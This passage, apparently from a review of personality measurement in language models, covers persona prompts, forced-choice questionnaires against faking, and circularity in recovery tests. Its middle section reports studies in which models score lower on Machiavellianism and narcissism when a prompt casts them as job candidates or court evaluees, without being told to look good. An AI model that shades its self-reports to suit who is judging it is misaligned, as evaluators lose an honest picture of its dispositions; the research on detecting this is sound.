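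When the descriptions set all five traits, Llama 2-Chat 13B characters assigned the lowest neuroticism level had a median neuroticism score of 3.79, well above the midpoint. When the descriptions set only neuroticism, the median was 1.70. Scores at the highest level hardly changed in that model or in GPT-4o mini, so the other traits mainly made calm characters look less calm. Overlapping adjectives may be part of the reason, since "gloomy", used for low extraversion, and "unsure", used for low conscientiousness, also suggest neuroticism.

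This matters for testing a correction because realistic personas have levels on all five traits. If a researcher asked a model like Llama 2-Chat 13B for low neuroticism as part of a full profile, both the raw and the corrected score would be far from the target, even without response bias.

### Status updates as a manipulation check

To get evidence from outside the questionnaire, Serapio-García and colleagues gave the same 2,250 descriptions to the largest model tested from each of four families (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) and asked for Facebook status updates by the person described, on subjects such as work, family and free time. Flan-PaLM wrote up to 100 updates per description, and each of the others up to 500. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on social media updates to estimate personality from text, then rated the results.

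Ratings of the text correlated with questionnaire scores at an average of 0.67 across the four models, compared with 0.38 for people. The prompted level also predicted the ratings, with rank correlations averaging 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.47 (Flan-PaLM, openness) to 0.89 (GPT-4o, agreeableness).

This agreement is good evidence that the descriptions changed more than which numbers the model picked on a rating scale. A rater that works from text does not favor a "4" or the last option, so at least those biases cannot explain the agreement.

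The comparison with people favors the models, though, because the researchers deliberately spread the characters from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and a wide spread raises correlations. Of the twenty correlations between prompted level and text rating, only GPT-4o's 0.89 exceeds the 0.87 that a model could reach by writing in two styles, one for low levels and one for high. The status updates are therefore stronger evidence that the prompts shifted traits in the intended direction than that they induced the middle levels.

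The models may also have partly repeated the descriptions. Serapio-García and colleagues hoped to avoid this by using status updates, which call for stories about daily life rather than self-description. Still, the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM's updates included "depressed" and "nervous" for extremely neurotic characters and "happy" for extremely stable ones, and all three are on the adjective list for neuroticism. People with those traits might well use these words, so their presence doesn't show that the model was copying. A stricter check would remove the listed adjectives from the updates before rating them.

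The prompt also told the models that the updates should reflect the person's character, so the test shows what a model writes when instructed to portray someone. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in real-world tasks with the same prompts.

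Other studies of prompted traits have used different checks. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), specifying a trait generally made it show up more strongly in the models' dialogues, clearly for openness and neuroticism but less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness. One possible explanation is that assistants already sound conscientious and agreeable, which leaves less room for change. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates social networks of personas with average trait levels of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, plans to check the personas by having them complete a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO before the simulation starts. That suits a study of networks, which only uses the questionnaire as a tool, but it could not serve as a check on a correction to the IPIP-NEO itself.

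### Biographies and demographic descriptions

Many personas describe a life without stating a trait level, and the model has to infer the character. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, used GPT-4 to write 310 biographies, each with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and some facts about personality. They matched the occupations to the 2021 census for England and Wales. GPT-4 then played each character and rated itself on 1,710 adjectives, using a nine-point scale and explaining every rating.

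The study repeats the 2004 experiment behind HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality that adds honesty-humility to rough counterparts of the Big Five. No biography had a target trait level, so Mercer and colleagues could not check individual scores. They instead used factor analysis, which groups adjectives that respondents rate similarly, to see whether the traits found in humans reappeared.

The adjective groups only partly matched the HEXACO personality traits. With six groups, three were highly consistent (coefficients of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.91) and resembled the negative ends of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. The other three had negative coefficients, so the adjectives within each tended to correlate negatively with one another. Counterparts of emotionality and conscientiousness emerged only when the researchers allowed a seventh group.

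All 310 characters also gave the same answer to seven adjectives, including "sadistic", "murderous" and "lewd", which Mercer and colleagues suspect is due to the model's safety training. The strongest link between an adjective and a group was 0.91, against 0.66 in the human data, which suggests that the characters were more uniform than real people. The biographies set no intended traits, so it isn't meaningful to ask whether unintended ones changed.

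Demographic descriptions give even less information about personality. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) tested such descriptions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*. They drew 1,000 real respondents from a large British personality survey and wrote a persona from each one's age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income and family situation. For comparison, they used 150 generic personas made of random everyday sentences. All the personas completed a Big Five questionnaire and eight related tests, which gave 13 scores in total.

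GPT-4's answers reached the usual 0.70 standard of consistency on all 13 scores with the generic personas, but on only four with the demographic personas. GPT-3.5's answers reached it on only three with the demographic personas. The demographic personas' answers clustered on 2 and 4 rather than at the extremes or the neutral middle, and they leaned toward the desirable end of every trait. The Big Five traits also correlated with one another more strongly than they do in people, clearly for the generic personas and more ambiguously for the demographic ones.

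The two models date from November 2023, and newer ones may do better, but the difficulty with using such personas for recovery would remain. The survey includes each respondent's real trait scores, but these don't work as target levels because people who fit the same description can have very different scores. A 40-year-old married teacher may be very anxious or not anxious at all. A model that gave every such teacher the average answer would be making a reasonable guess but would still be wrong about most of them. Low agreement with the real scores could therefore reflect missing information in the description as much as a faulty questionnaire.

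Evidence that personas have the intended effect outside questionnaires is also weak. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that demographic personas shifted questionnaire answers in the directions expected for each group, but the models' text generation probabilities shifted in no coherent direction.

### Personas measured in several ways

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) compares stated traits with other kinds of description. User simulators are models that play a person talking to an assistant, so that developers can train or evaluate the assistant. Part of the study covers 75 well-known people and fictional characters from Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on personalities. The study uses these votes to set a reference level for each Big Five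 trait.

Each persona went through three kinds of measurement, all covering the same six facets of personality:

- A self-report of 18 Likert items, which the persona answered five times with the items in a different order.
- Thirty everyday situations with a choice of actions, where every option has a score fixed in advance.
- Eighteen open questions about concrete behavior, which another language model scored against a written guide.

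One type of description stated the character's traits outright, and others gave only a name, encyclopedia text or material from the character's recorded dialogue. Self-reports had a correlation of 0.95 with the website's votes when the traits were stated, compared with about 0.30 for the two descriptions based on dialogue. The content of the text mattered much more than its length. The encyclopedia passages averaged about 11,700 tokens (word fragments), yet the model's behavior matched the votes less closely with them than with only a name.

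The situations and open questions serve as a manipulation check outside the self-report. With stated traits, the profiles from these two formats correlated with the votes at 0.84 to 0.91 in the four models that played the personas. The concordance coefficient, which falls when scores have the wrong level or spread, was lower, at 0.71 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues trace similar gaps between behavior and self-report to shifted averages and compressed scales. The personas thus tended to understate differences rather than exaggerate them.

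The evidence on unintended traits is mixed. For the website's characters, scores for the same facet across the three formats agreed more closely than scores for different facets did in 68% of comparisons. A response style that raised or lowered every facet together would not produce this pattern, but the other 32% could reflect leakage between traits. The votes also cover only the five broad traits, and two of the six facets share a reference value.

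The situations are the most useful part of this design for testing a correction. They involve no self-ratings and are scored with a fixed table, so a habit of choosing high numbers or a lenient judge can't inflate the result. But the same model still plays the character in every format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared response style could account for some of the agreement.

### Why good tracking does not test a correction

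These studies report only raw scores. They show that a graded instruction can produce respondents in a known order, which a recovery test needs, but none of them compares raw scores with corrected ones.

Serapio-García and colleagues presented questionnaire items one at a time, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least socially desirable responding in GPT-4, so a correction also had little to improve. When raw scores already have a rank correlation of 0.97 with the targets, a correction can hardly raise it, even if some bias remains. GPT-4o's median neuroticism of 4.60 at the highest level could reflect a mild response bias, a model expressing the trait slightly less strongly than instructed, or uneven spacing between "very" and "extremely".

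Okada and colleagues tested forced choice on fifty target profiles, adding a source of bias and a corrected score. However, when a persona's description names the traits, recovering them may be circular.

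## A forced-choice correction tested on fifty personas

Okada and colleagues combined features that the persona studies lacked. Their respondents have target levels on all five traits, the researchers can switch a bias on and off, and every respondent answers both a Likert questionnaire and a forced-choice version designed to resist the bias. The researchers switch on the bias with a method from research on people, in which psychologists tell some respondents to answer honestly and others to make a good impression. The wording of the instruction goes back to a 1997 study by the psychologist Adrian Furnham.

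### Faking experiments with people

Topping and O'Gorman (1997), in *Effects of Faking Set on Validity of the Neo-FFI*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 121 university students. Some answered it as part of an exercise to collect norms, and the others were explicitly told to create a favorable impression. Average scores differed between the groups on every trait except openness. People who had known each student for at least a year also rated them. Among the students who faked, questionnaire scores matched these ratings less well than among the others on every trait except agreeableness.

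The drop in agreement is the more useful result for testing a correction. If faking had shifted every student's score by the same amount, the correlation with the acquaintances' ratings would not have changed, so faking must have changed the differences between students too. The ratings served as the standard for comparison, as target levels do in a recovery test, although acquaintances can be wrong about a person and a target level is correct by design.

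Forced choice makes faking harder because a respondent who must choose which of two flattering statements fits better can't fully claim both. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier studies of people to compare the format with ordinary ratings. According to Stehlík's *Fighting with faking in personality assessments* (2024), it included only studies with matched questionnaires in the two formats, and examined faking both as a shift in average scores and as a loss of validity. An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), found that forced choice resisted faking more consistently when the statements were balanced in desirability and the scoring allowed comparisons between respondents. Respondents still inflated job-relevant traits more than others. A statement's appeal therefore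 depends partly on what the respondent is trying to obtain, which a general desirability rating misses.

### Forced choice in models without a known answer

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the forced-choice format to language models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. They divided a 120-item Big Five questionnaire into blocks of three statements, each about a different trait, and asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rank the statements in each block from most to least like themselves. The same six models had rated each statement's desirability on a 10-point scale, and the ratings within a block could differ by no more than two points. The researchers built five versions of the test with different groupings and presented every block in all six possible orders.

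Li and colleagues gave a forward-keyed statement 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, and reversed the points for a reverse-keyed statement. They reported that forced choice separated the traits more clearly than Likert ratings did. For example, agreeableness and conscientiousness were almost equal on the Likert version, but conscientiousness was well ahead in most models' rankings. The scoring alone could produce this gap, because a model that slightly but consistently favors the conscientious statement gives it as many points as a model that strongly favors it.

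The reliability comparison is also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues used a different index for each format. The forced-choice index, which measures how often the model ranks two statements the same way when they are presented in a different order, ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. The Likert index, which measures how closely the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items agree after the reverse-keyed scores are flipped, ranged from 0.33 to 0.85. A model that ranked at random would average about 0.66 on the forced-choice index, and one that answered 4 to every item on the seven-point Likert scale would get a perfect 1. The higher forced-choice numbers are therefore not evidence of better measurement.

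The models also scored much lower on extraversion in the forced-choice version. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower score is closer to the models' intrinsic character, since a language model has no real need for parties or friendships. They may be right, but they tested only default models, so they had no target level to compare either score with.

### Building pairs of equally desirable statements

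Okada and colleagues started from a public set of 100 Big Five statements and dropped two about voting because voting depends on politics and eligibility as well as personality. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable each of the remaining 98 characteristics is for an adult, on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times in shuffled order, and a statement's desirability is the average of its 60 ratings.

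The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. To check them against human opinion, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives from a published list with human desirability norms. Each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ones. This is good evidence that the models can predict what people approve of, although the test used single adjectives rather than the questionnaire's statements.

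An optimization program then chose 30 pairs. It first made the largest desirability gap within any pair as small as possible, and then minimized the total squared gap without letting the largest one grow. The pairs had to satisfy several conditions:

- The two statements in a pair measure different traits, and no statement appears twice.
- Each trait appears 12 times, and each of the ten combinations of two traits appears in three pairs.
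- Between 40% and 60% of the pairs combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one.
- At least 30% of the statements for each trait are forward-keyed, and at least 30% are reverse-keyed.

The largest gap between paired statements in the finished questionnaire is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03, whereas Li and colleagues allowed gaps of up to two points out of ten. For example, "Worry about things" (2.70) is paired with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63), and "Make friends easily" with "Get chores done right away" (both 8.07).

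Some matches are less exact than they appear, because the rating scale ends at 1 and 9. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both average 9.00, so all 60 ratings of each statement were 9, and the scale can't show whether one is more admirable than the other. The same problem affects "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02). A respondent trying to make a good impression would probably rather admit to disliking itself than to hurting others.

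For each pair, the model answers on a seven-point scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same". In the Likert version, the model rates the same 60 statements one by one from 1 to 7.

### Scoring a choice between two traits

The simplest way to score such a questionnaire would be to count how often a respondent prefers the statements for each trait. With 30 pairs, the five counts always add up to 30, so a respondent can gain on conscientiousness only by losing on another trait. If five scores have a constant sum and equal variances, the correlations between them must average −0.25 even when the traits are unrelated. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They can be used to compare a respondent's traits with each other, but not to conclude that one respondent is more conscientious than another.

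The severity of this problem varies among real forced-choice questionnaires. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples of people who answered matched questionnaires in both formats, found that correlations between traits were meaningfully lower in the forced-choice versions, though the size of the difference varied considerably.

Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian item response model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which treats each choice as the result of comparing two hidden quantities. Each statement has a utility for the respondent, roughly how well it describes them:

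utility = key × discrimination × trait level

The key is +1 or −1, as before. The discrimination is a positive number that measures how strongly the statement depends on its trait. The trait level is in standard deviations from the average. The model subtracts the left statement's utility from the right one's and divides by √2. Six thresholds for each pair then convert this difference into probabilities for the seven possible answers. Fitting the model means estimating the trait levels, discriminations and thresholds together from all the answers.

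In a pair with "Worry about things" on the left and "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" on the right, the left statement is forward-keyed for neuroticism and the right one is reverse-keyed for openness. If both discriminations are 1 and the respondent is one standard deviation above average on both traits, the utilities are 1 and −1. The scaled difference is then (−1 − 1)/√2 = −1.41, which favors the left statement. With evenly spaced thresholds from −2.5 to 2.5, the respondent has a 71% chance of choosing one of the three answers on that side.

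| Respondent | Utility of "Worry about things" | Utility of "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism +1, openness +1, answering honestly | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| The same respondent, exaggerating by one unit in the desirable direction on both traits | 0 | −2 | −1.41 |
| Neuroticism 0, openness +2, answering honestly | 0 | −2 | −1.41 |
| Neuroticism +1, openness −1, answering honestly | 1 | 1 | 0 |

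On a Likert questionnaire, the exaggerating respondent would rate both statements lower than before and look like the calmer, more open respondent in the third row. In the paired format, exaggerating doesn't change the answer, which is the protection the format is meant to provide. But the third respondent also gives this answer, even though its traits really are different, so the scoring model needs other pairs to tell the two respondents apart.

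### What the experiment found

Okada and colleagues drew 50 target profiles at random from a distribution in which the five traits correlate as they do in people. They rounded each trait's target to one of nine levels and described it in one sentence, using the graded adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues. Rounding loses little information, since the levels correlate at about 0.98 with the original targets. They gave the same 50 personas to nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.5.

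Every persona answered both formats twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told "to give a really good impression." This produced 1,800 completed questionnaires containing 81,000 answers. For each format, the researchers fitted one scoring model to the answers of all nine models under both instructions, so that honest and faked scores would be on the same scale.

The researchers measured faking with an effect size, d_z. For each persona, they subtracted the honest score from the faked one, reversing the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a shift toward the desirable end. d_z is the mean of these 50 differences divided by their standard deviation. The researchers treat values up to 0.2 as negligible, values from 0.2 to 0.5 as a reason for caution, and larger values as a reason to avoid the format. They measured recovery as the correlation between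 estimated and target levels across personas, and consider 0.70 strong and 0.50 acceptable.

In the Likert format, the fake-good instruction shifted scores toward the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait, and the shifts were consistently large. In the paired format, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, though not negligible for some models. The Likert shifts were similar in size to those that Speer and colleagues report for people told to fake. Okada and colleagues treat this comparison cautiously because the human studies used many different questionnaires and scoring methods and did not always control desirability.

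Recovery under honest answering was often moderately lower in the paired format than in the Likert format, though most models still reached at least 0.50 with pairs. The drop varied between model families, and larger models from the same company did not consistently do better. The faking shift was smaller in the paired format for every model, and it fell most in the models with the largest Likert shifts. This pattern is weak evidence about those models, because any format that brings every model's shift close to zero will reduce the largest shifts the most.

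A recovery of 0.50 is a low standard when the experimenter chose the targets, because differences in the targets account for only a quarter of the variation in the scores. The estimates are also imprecise with only 50 personas. If a single trait has a correlation of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. Averaging over five traits narrows this range, but a model just above the threshold for "strong" is not clearly different from one just below it. Correlation also misses errors in the level and spread of scores, as explained earlier.

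### What the matched pairs leave out

The drop in recovery may come from the questionnaire's design, because matching statements on desirability rules out pairs such as "Respect others" with "Shirk my duties". The answer to that pair would depend on agreeableness plus conscientiousness, so a respondent high on both would answer differently from one low on both. Such mixed pairs help a scoring model estimate absolute trait levels, but they are easy to fake because one statement is plainly more flattering. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* examines the choice between mixed and matched pairs in questionnaires for people.

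Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of pairs to be mixed, with one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed statement, and their questionnaire has exactly 40% (12 of 30). All 12 mixed pairs involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits whose high end is undesirable, so both statements in a pair such as "Often feel blue" and "Don't put my mind on the task at hand" are unflattering. Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, would make every pair compare two statements from the same end of their traits.

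If all the statements have equal discriminations, a respondent who moves up by the same amount on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and emotional stability gives the same answers to all 30 pairs. That explains how the format can resist a general attempt to look good. It also means that two respondents would get the same scores even if one really is higher than the other on all five traits by equal amounts.

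Unequal discriminations restore some of the missing information about the overall trait level. In the earlier example, suppose the discrimination is 1.5 for "Worry about things" and 0.5 for "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas". The honest respondent still has a scaled difference of −1.41, but exaggerating by one unit on both traits changes it to −0.71, so the answer may change. A genuine improvement of the same size would shift the difference equally, so the property that lets the questionnaire detect real differences in overall level also makes it vulnerable to faking.

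The size of the potential loss can be calculated from the correlations that Okada and colleagues used to draw their profiles. The desirable ends of the traits tend to go together in people, so some personas are above average on most traits and others are below. The average of a persona's five traits, scored toward the desirable end, accounts for about 45% of the variation in the targets. If a paired questionnaire measured every difference between a persona's traits perfectly but gave no information about this average, each score would be the trait level minus the persona's average. These scores would correlate with the targets at about 0.74 on every trait.

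An error-free questionnaire with this blind spot would still pass the 0.70 threshold for strong recovery. The real questionnaire has unequal discriminations, so it may not lose all information about a persona's average trait level, but it also has noisy answers and personas that the models may not fully adopt. The loss should be easiest to detect in personas with unusually desirable or undesirable profiles. A researcher could include several personas that are high on all five traits or low on all five, and check whether their paired scores move toward the middle.

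The blind spot matters most when researchers compare default models, as many want to do. If some models really are more considerate and careful than others, the paired format could hide that difference along with the bias.

Okada and colleagues offer another reason for the lower recovery. Both formats use 60 statements, but the Likert version collects 60 answers and the paired version only 30. This may explain part of the drop, though halving a good questionnaire usually has a modest effect. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.90, halving the number of answers lowers it to 0.82 and lowers the correlation with the true level from about 0.95 to 0.90. The researchers recommend comparing the formats with equal numbers of answers or equal statistical information, which would help separate the two explanations.

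### Recovery while faking

The paired format is meant to give better scores when respondents are trying to look good. Okada and colleagues define recovery for both instructions, but their comparison, which plots each model's faking shift against its recovery, uses only recovery under honest answering. It shows how much recovery the correction loses when the bias is absent, but a recovery test of this correction depends on whether the paired scores are closer to the targets than the Likert scores when the bias is present, which remains unanswered.

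A d_z near zero doesn't guarantee recovery, because d_z describes only the average shift across personas. Suppose three personas have neuroticism targets of −1, 0 and +1, and their honest scores match. If the instruction to fake has no effect on their answers to the pairs, their faked scores are also −1, 0 and +1, so the average shift is zero and recovery is perfect. Now suppose that each persona, seeing two equally flattering statements, stops answering in character and chooses "about the same" every time. All three scores are then close to 0. The anxious persona's score has fallen by about one point and the calm one's has risen by about one, so the average shift is still about zero, but the scores no longer contain any information about neuroticism.

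Either response to faking would produce average shifts close to zero, like many of those in the paired format. The models' actual behavior could lie anywhere between the two. Correlating the faked scores with the targets would show which is closer, and the experiment has already collected the answers needed. The Likert format needs the same check. Its scores would recover the targets as well as before if faking shifted every persona's score by the same amount, and much worse if faking pushed every persona toward the same ideal profile. Topping and O'Gorman's results with students suggest that, in people at least, faking does more than shift everyone's score equally.

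A noisy questionnaire can also look more resistant to faking than it is when the effect is measured with d_z. Suppose that faking raises a trait by 0.5 on average and that the true shift varies between personas with a standard deviation of 0.3. If each score has a random error of 0.3, the differences between faked and honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.52, and d_z is 0.96. If the random error is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.90 and d_z is 0.56. The noisier questionnaire appears to reduce the effect of faking by more than 40%, although the effect is the same in both cases. The paired format is likely to be noisier because it has half as many answers. The raw shift in trait units would also be useful, although less informative answers can shrink that too, because the scoring model pulls uncertain estimates toward the average.

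The change between formats is still probably real. The reduction was pronounced in every model, and the matching gives a clear reason to expect it. But a smaller shift can come from better measurement, noise or a loss of trait information.

### Who judged the statements, and who faked

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of the statements and then answered the questionnaire built from their ratings. Because the pairs are matched on these two models' own judgments, the test may be easier for them than for a model with different views. Large differences are unlikely, since the two raters agree very closely with each other and also agree with human norms. Still, neither rater comes from Anthropic, and three of the models that answered the questionnaire do. Ratings from people or from a model outside the experiment would avoid the overlap. The two raters could also share a mistaken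 idea of what looks good, which comparing them with each other would not reveal.

A more serious limit is that the experiment tests forced choice against faking on request, not against a model's unprompted tendency to give socially desirable answers. Every prompt begins with the persona description and an instruction to answer "AS THIS PERSON would". The fake-good version then asks the respondent to present itself in the best possible light. A model playing an extremely anxious character could interpret this as a request to portray an anxious person trying to hide their anxiety, or it could drop the character and describe an ideal person.

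In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the distinction matters. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, on the Dark Triad, three socially disapproved traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The test contains about 1,000 everyday situations per trait. Each situation has four possible responses, two of which express the trait, and a model's score is the proportion of situations in which it chooses one of those two.

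The researchers gave each model a neutral prompt saying that its answers were private and would not be judged. They then changed only the setting. In one version, the model was a candidate for a job at a psychological treatment center. In another, a court was evaluating whether it was ready to return to society. These prompts did not tell the model to look good, but most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, especially in the job setting. Psychopathy scores were already close to zero in most models, so they had little room to fall.

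In two further settings, undesirable answers could be useful, for example in an evaluation for a leadership post that would involve decisions harming employees. When the prompt only implied that such answers would help, scores rose unevenly and sometimes fell. With explicit instructions to project a ruthless profile for the same post, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. Safety training may complicate the comparison, since GPT-4.1 left 37% to 61% of the questions unanswered in some of the explicit conditions, and its scores cover only the questions it answered.

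This difference between hint and instruction concerns faking bad, so it doesn't directly apply to the fake-good shifts that Okada and colleagues measured. But it is a reason not to treat an instructed shift as an estimate of the spontaneous one. The size of the spontaneous shift matters because the paired format lowers recovery even without faking. If models shift only slightly without being told to, the Likert scores could remain closer to the targets than the paired scores, and the correction would do more harm than good. If they shift strongly, the paired format may be worth using despite the lower recovery.

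In the Dark Triad test, the model chooses what to do in each situation instead of rating itself, yet the scores still moved with the setting. Choosing between actions therefore gives no protection when some are obviously more acceptable than others. A study of people, *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, built forced-choice measures for such traits because the traits' unpleasantness gives respondents a motive and an opportunity to fake. The experiment by Popa and colleagues had no matched version, so it doesn't test a correction.

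Popa and colleagues also don't use known targets. They measure every change from the model's own score under the neutral prompt, without personas or any other induced trait levels. That baseline might already understate the model's tendencies. A psychopathy score near zero could mean that the model would rarely act that way, or that it avoided psychopathic answers because people disapprove of them, even when told that nobody would judge it.

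## The circularity of testing with persona prompts

Okada and colleagues told each model how anxious or agreeable its character was, then asked it questions about anxiety and agreeableness. A model could do well on such a test just by reading the description carefully. The same worry applies to every recovery test that sets its target levels with a written persona.

### The argument

The objection has four premises, which lead to a modest conclusion:

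1. The persona states the trait in words, for example "You are very talkative."
2. The questionnaire asks about the trait in similar words. One item in the Big Five Inventory is "Is talkative."
3. A model can match the two and work out which answer the description calls for, as a student does with a comprehension question about a passage.
4. Working out the answer requires no change in the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when nobody asks it to describe a character.
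5. Close agreement between scores and target levels may therefore show only that the model understood the description.

A short computer program with no personality could pass this test. It could search the persona for a phrase about talking and answer "Is talkative" with 5 for "very talkative", 4 for "a bit talkative", 3 for "neither quiet nor talkative", 2 for "a bit quiet" and 1 for "very quiet". For the reverse-keyed item "Tends to be quiet", it would give the opposite answers. Its scores would match the targets exactly, with a correlation and a slope of 1.

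A language model may well do more than this lookup program. Serapio-García and colleagues found that graded descriptions also changed the status updates that models wrote, and a lookup program could not write such updates. But questionnaire scores alone cannot show this change.

The first two premises hold better in some studies than in others. The prompt "You are extremely tense" and the test item "I worry about things" share no important words, so matching them requires knowing that tense people tend to worry. That is common knowledge, though, so avoiding shared words makes the match less direct but doesn't remove it.

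### A nearly closed loop

*The Personality Trap* used the same questionnaire to set the target levels and to test whether models recovered them. It started with 826 copies of the EPQR-A, a personality questionnaire with 24 yes/no questions, that GPT-4o had filled in while playing simulated people. There are six questions each on extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior. The other six form a "lie scale", which asks about small faults that most people have and is meant to detect socially desirable responding.

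Five models received each set of answers and wrote a biography of the person, with an instruction not to mention the questions. Each model then answered the EPQR-A again as the people it had described. GPT-4o reproduced 98% of the original extraversion answers and 93% of the neuroticism answers. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reproduced 88% and 76%.

The biographies often paraphrased the questions despite the instruction. One character "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", and the corresponding question is "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" A model can take its answer to this question directly from the biography.

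To see whether the traits went deeper than the wording of one questionnaire, the researchers also gave the personas the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the model, and neuroticism scores at 0.70 to 0.93. The researchers take these correlations as a sign that the personas embed the traits more deeply. But the second questionnaire repeats much of the first:

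| EPQR-A question | Big Five Inventory item |
|---|---|
| Are you a talkative person? | Is talkative |
| Are you a worrier? | Worries a lot |
| Would you call yourself a nervous person? | Gets nervous easily |
| Does your mood often go up and down? | Can be moody |

A biography that determines the answers to the questions on the left also determines the answers to the items on the right. The spread of the starting scores also made a high correlation easier to produce. Extraversion ran from 0 to 6 with an average of 2.26 and a standard deviation of 2.79, close to the maximum of about 2.91 possible with that average. Nearly all the simulated people must therefore have been near one end of the scale or the other, so a model only had to tell two types of person apart.

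The second questionnaire is more informative about traits the first one doesn't cover. The EPQR-A has no agreeableness scale, so the models had to fill in that trait. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet personas, extraversion on the EPQR-A correlated at 0.86 with agreeableness on the Big Five Inventory, compared with 0.29 in the GPT-3.5 personas. Both models worked from the same 826 sets of answers, so the difference comes from the models. A researcher who used such personas to check for leakage between traits would have trouble separating leakage in the scoring from associations the model added when writing the personas.

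The loop can also make a response bias part of the known answer. The starting answers averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the lie scale, so almost every simulated person denied ever having cheated at a game or taken even a pin that belonged to someone else. In a human sample, psychologists would suspect socially desirable responding. The models instead treated the denials as facts and described characters with "a strong moral compass". These characters scored between 5.2 and 5.9 on the lie scale when they retook the questionnaire. If the original denials reflected a response bias, a correction that removed it would move the scores away from the targets, and the test would count that as an error. Target levels therefore need to come from the experimenter's specification, or at least from answers free of the bias under test.

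### How easily models recognize what an item measures

The circularity argument depends on item transparency, because a model can match a description to an item only if it can identify what the item is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* measures transparency for standard questionnaire items and for realistic responses to real questions. The items come from two Big Five questionnaires and two questionnaires on Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The 520 responses answer 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, forums or an advice column.

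To find out which traits and values the realistic responses express, earlier researchers asked 681 people to rate how close each response was to their own thinking and to complete short questionnaires. A response counted as expressing a trait if its ratings correlated with that trait at 0.30 or more. One response associated with agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and does not explicitly mention kindness or cooperation.

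The researchers then used a sentence encoder, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The researchers matched each text to the trait or value with the closest definition. The matches were correct for 77–81% of the standard items. For the realistic responses, they were little better than chance, with 11% correct for the ten values, where guessing would get 10%, and 26% for the five traits, where guessing would get 20%. Language models showed a similar gap when the researchers asked them directly whether a text measured a given trait. Their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches and reaches 1 for perfect recognition, was 0.69–0.83 for the standard questionnaires and 0.09 for the realistic responses.

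Hidden wording may not explain all of this gap. A correlation of 0.30 is modest, so the realistic responses also express their traits more weakly than a questionnaire item does. Still, the standard items are easy to identify, as the second and third premises of the circularity argument require.

#### Consistency without a persona

The eight open models in the study gave consistent answers to the standard questionnaires. Grouping items by the value they measure explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers to the 40-item values questionnaire, compared with 23% for random groups. For the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the figures were 49% and 9%.

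For the realistic responses, the researchers scored each model by how probable it was to generate each response, rather than asking it for ratings. Grouping by trait or value explained no more of the variation in these scores than random grouping did. Grouping by value did explain some of the variation in human ratings of the same responses (8.4%, against 2.3% by chance), so the responses themselves probably don't fully explain the models' result.

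The two methods also ranked a model's traits or values differently. The average rank correlation between questionnaire scores and generation probabilities was between 0.11 and 0.31, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 between two questionnaires for the same traits or values. Two transparent questionnaires can therefore agree with each other while both fail to describe what a model tends to write.

#### Rewording the items

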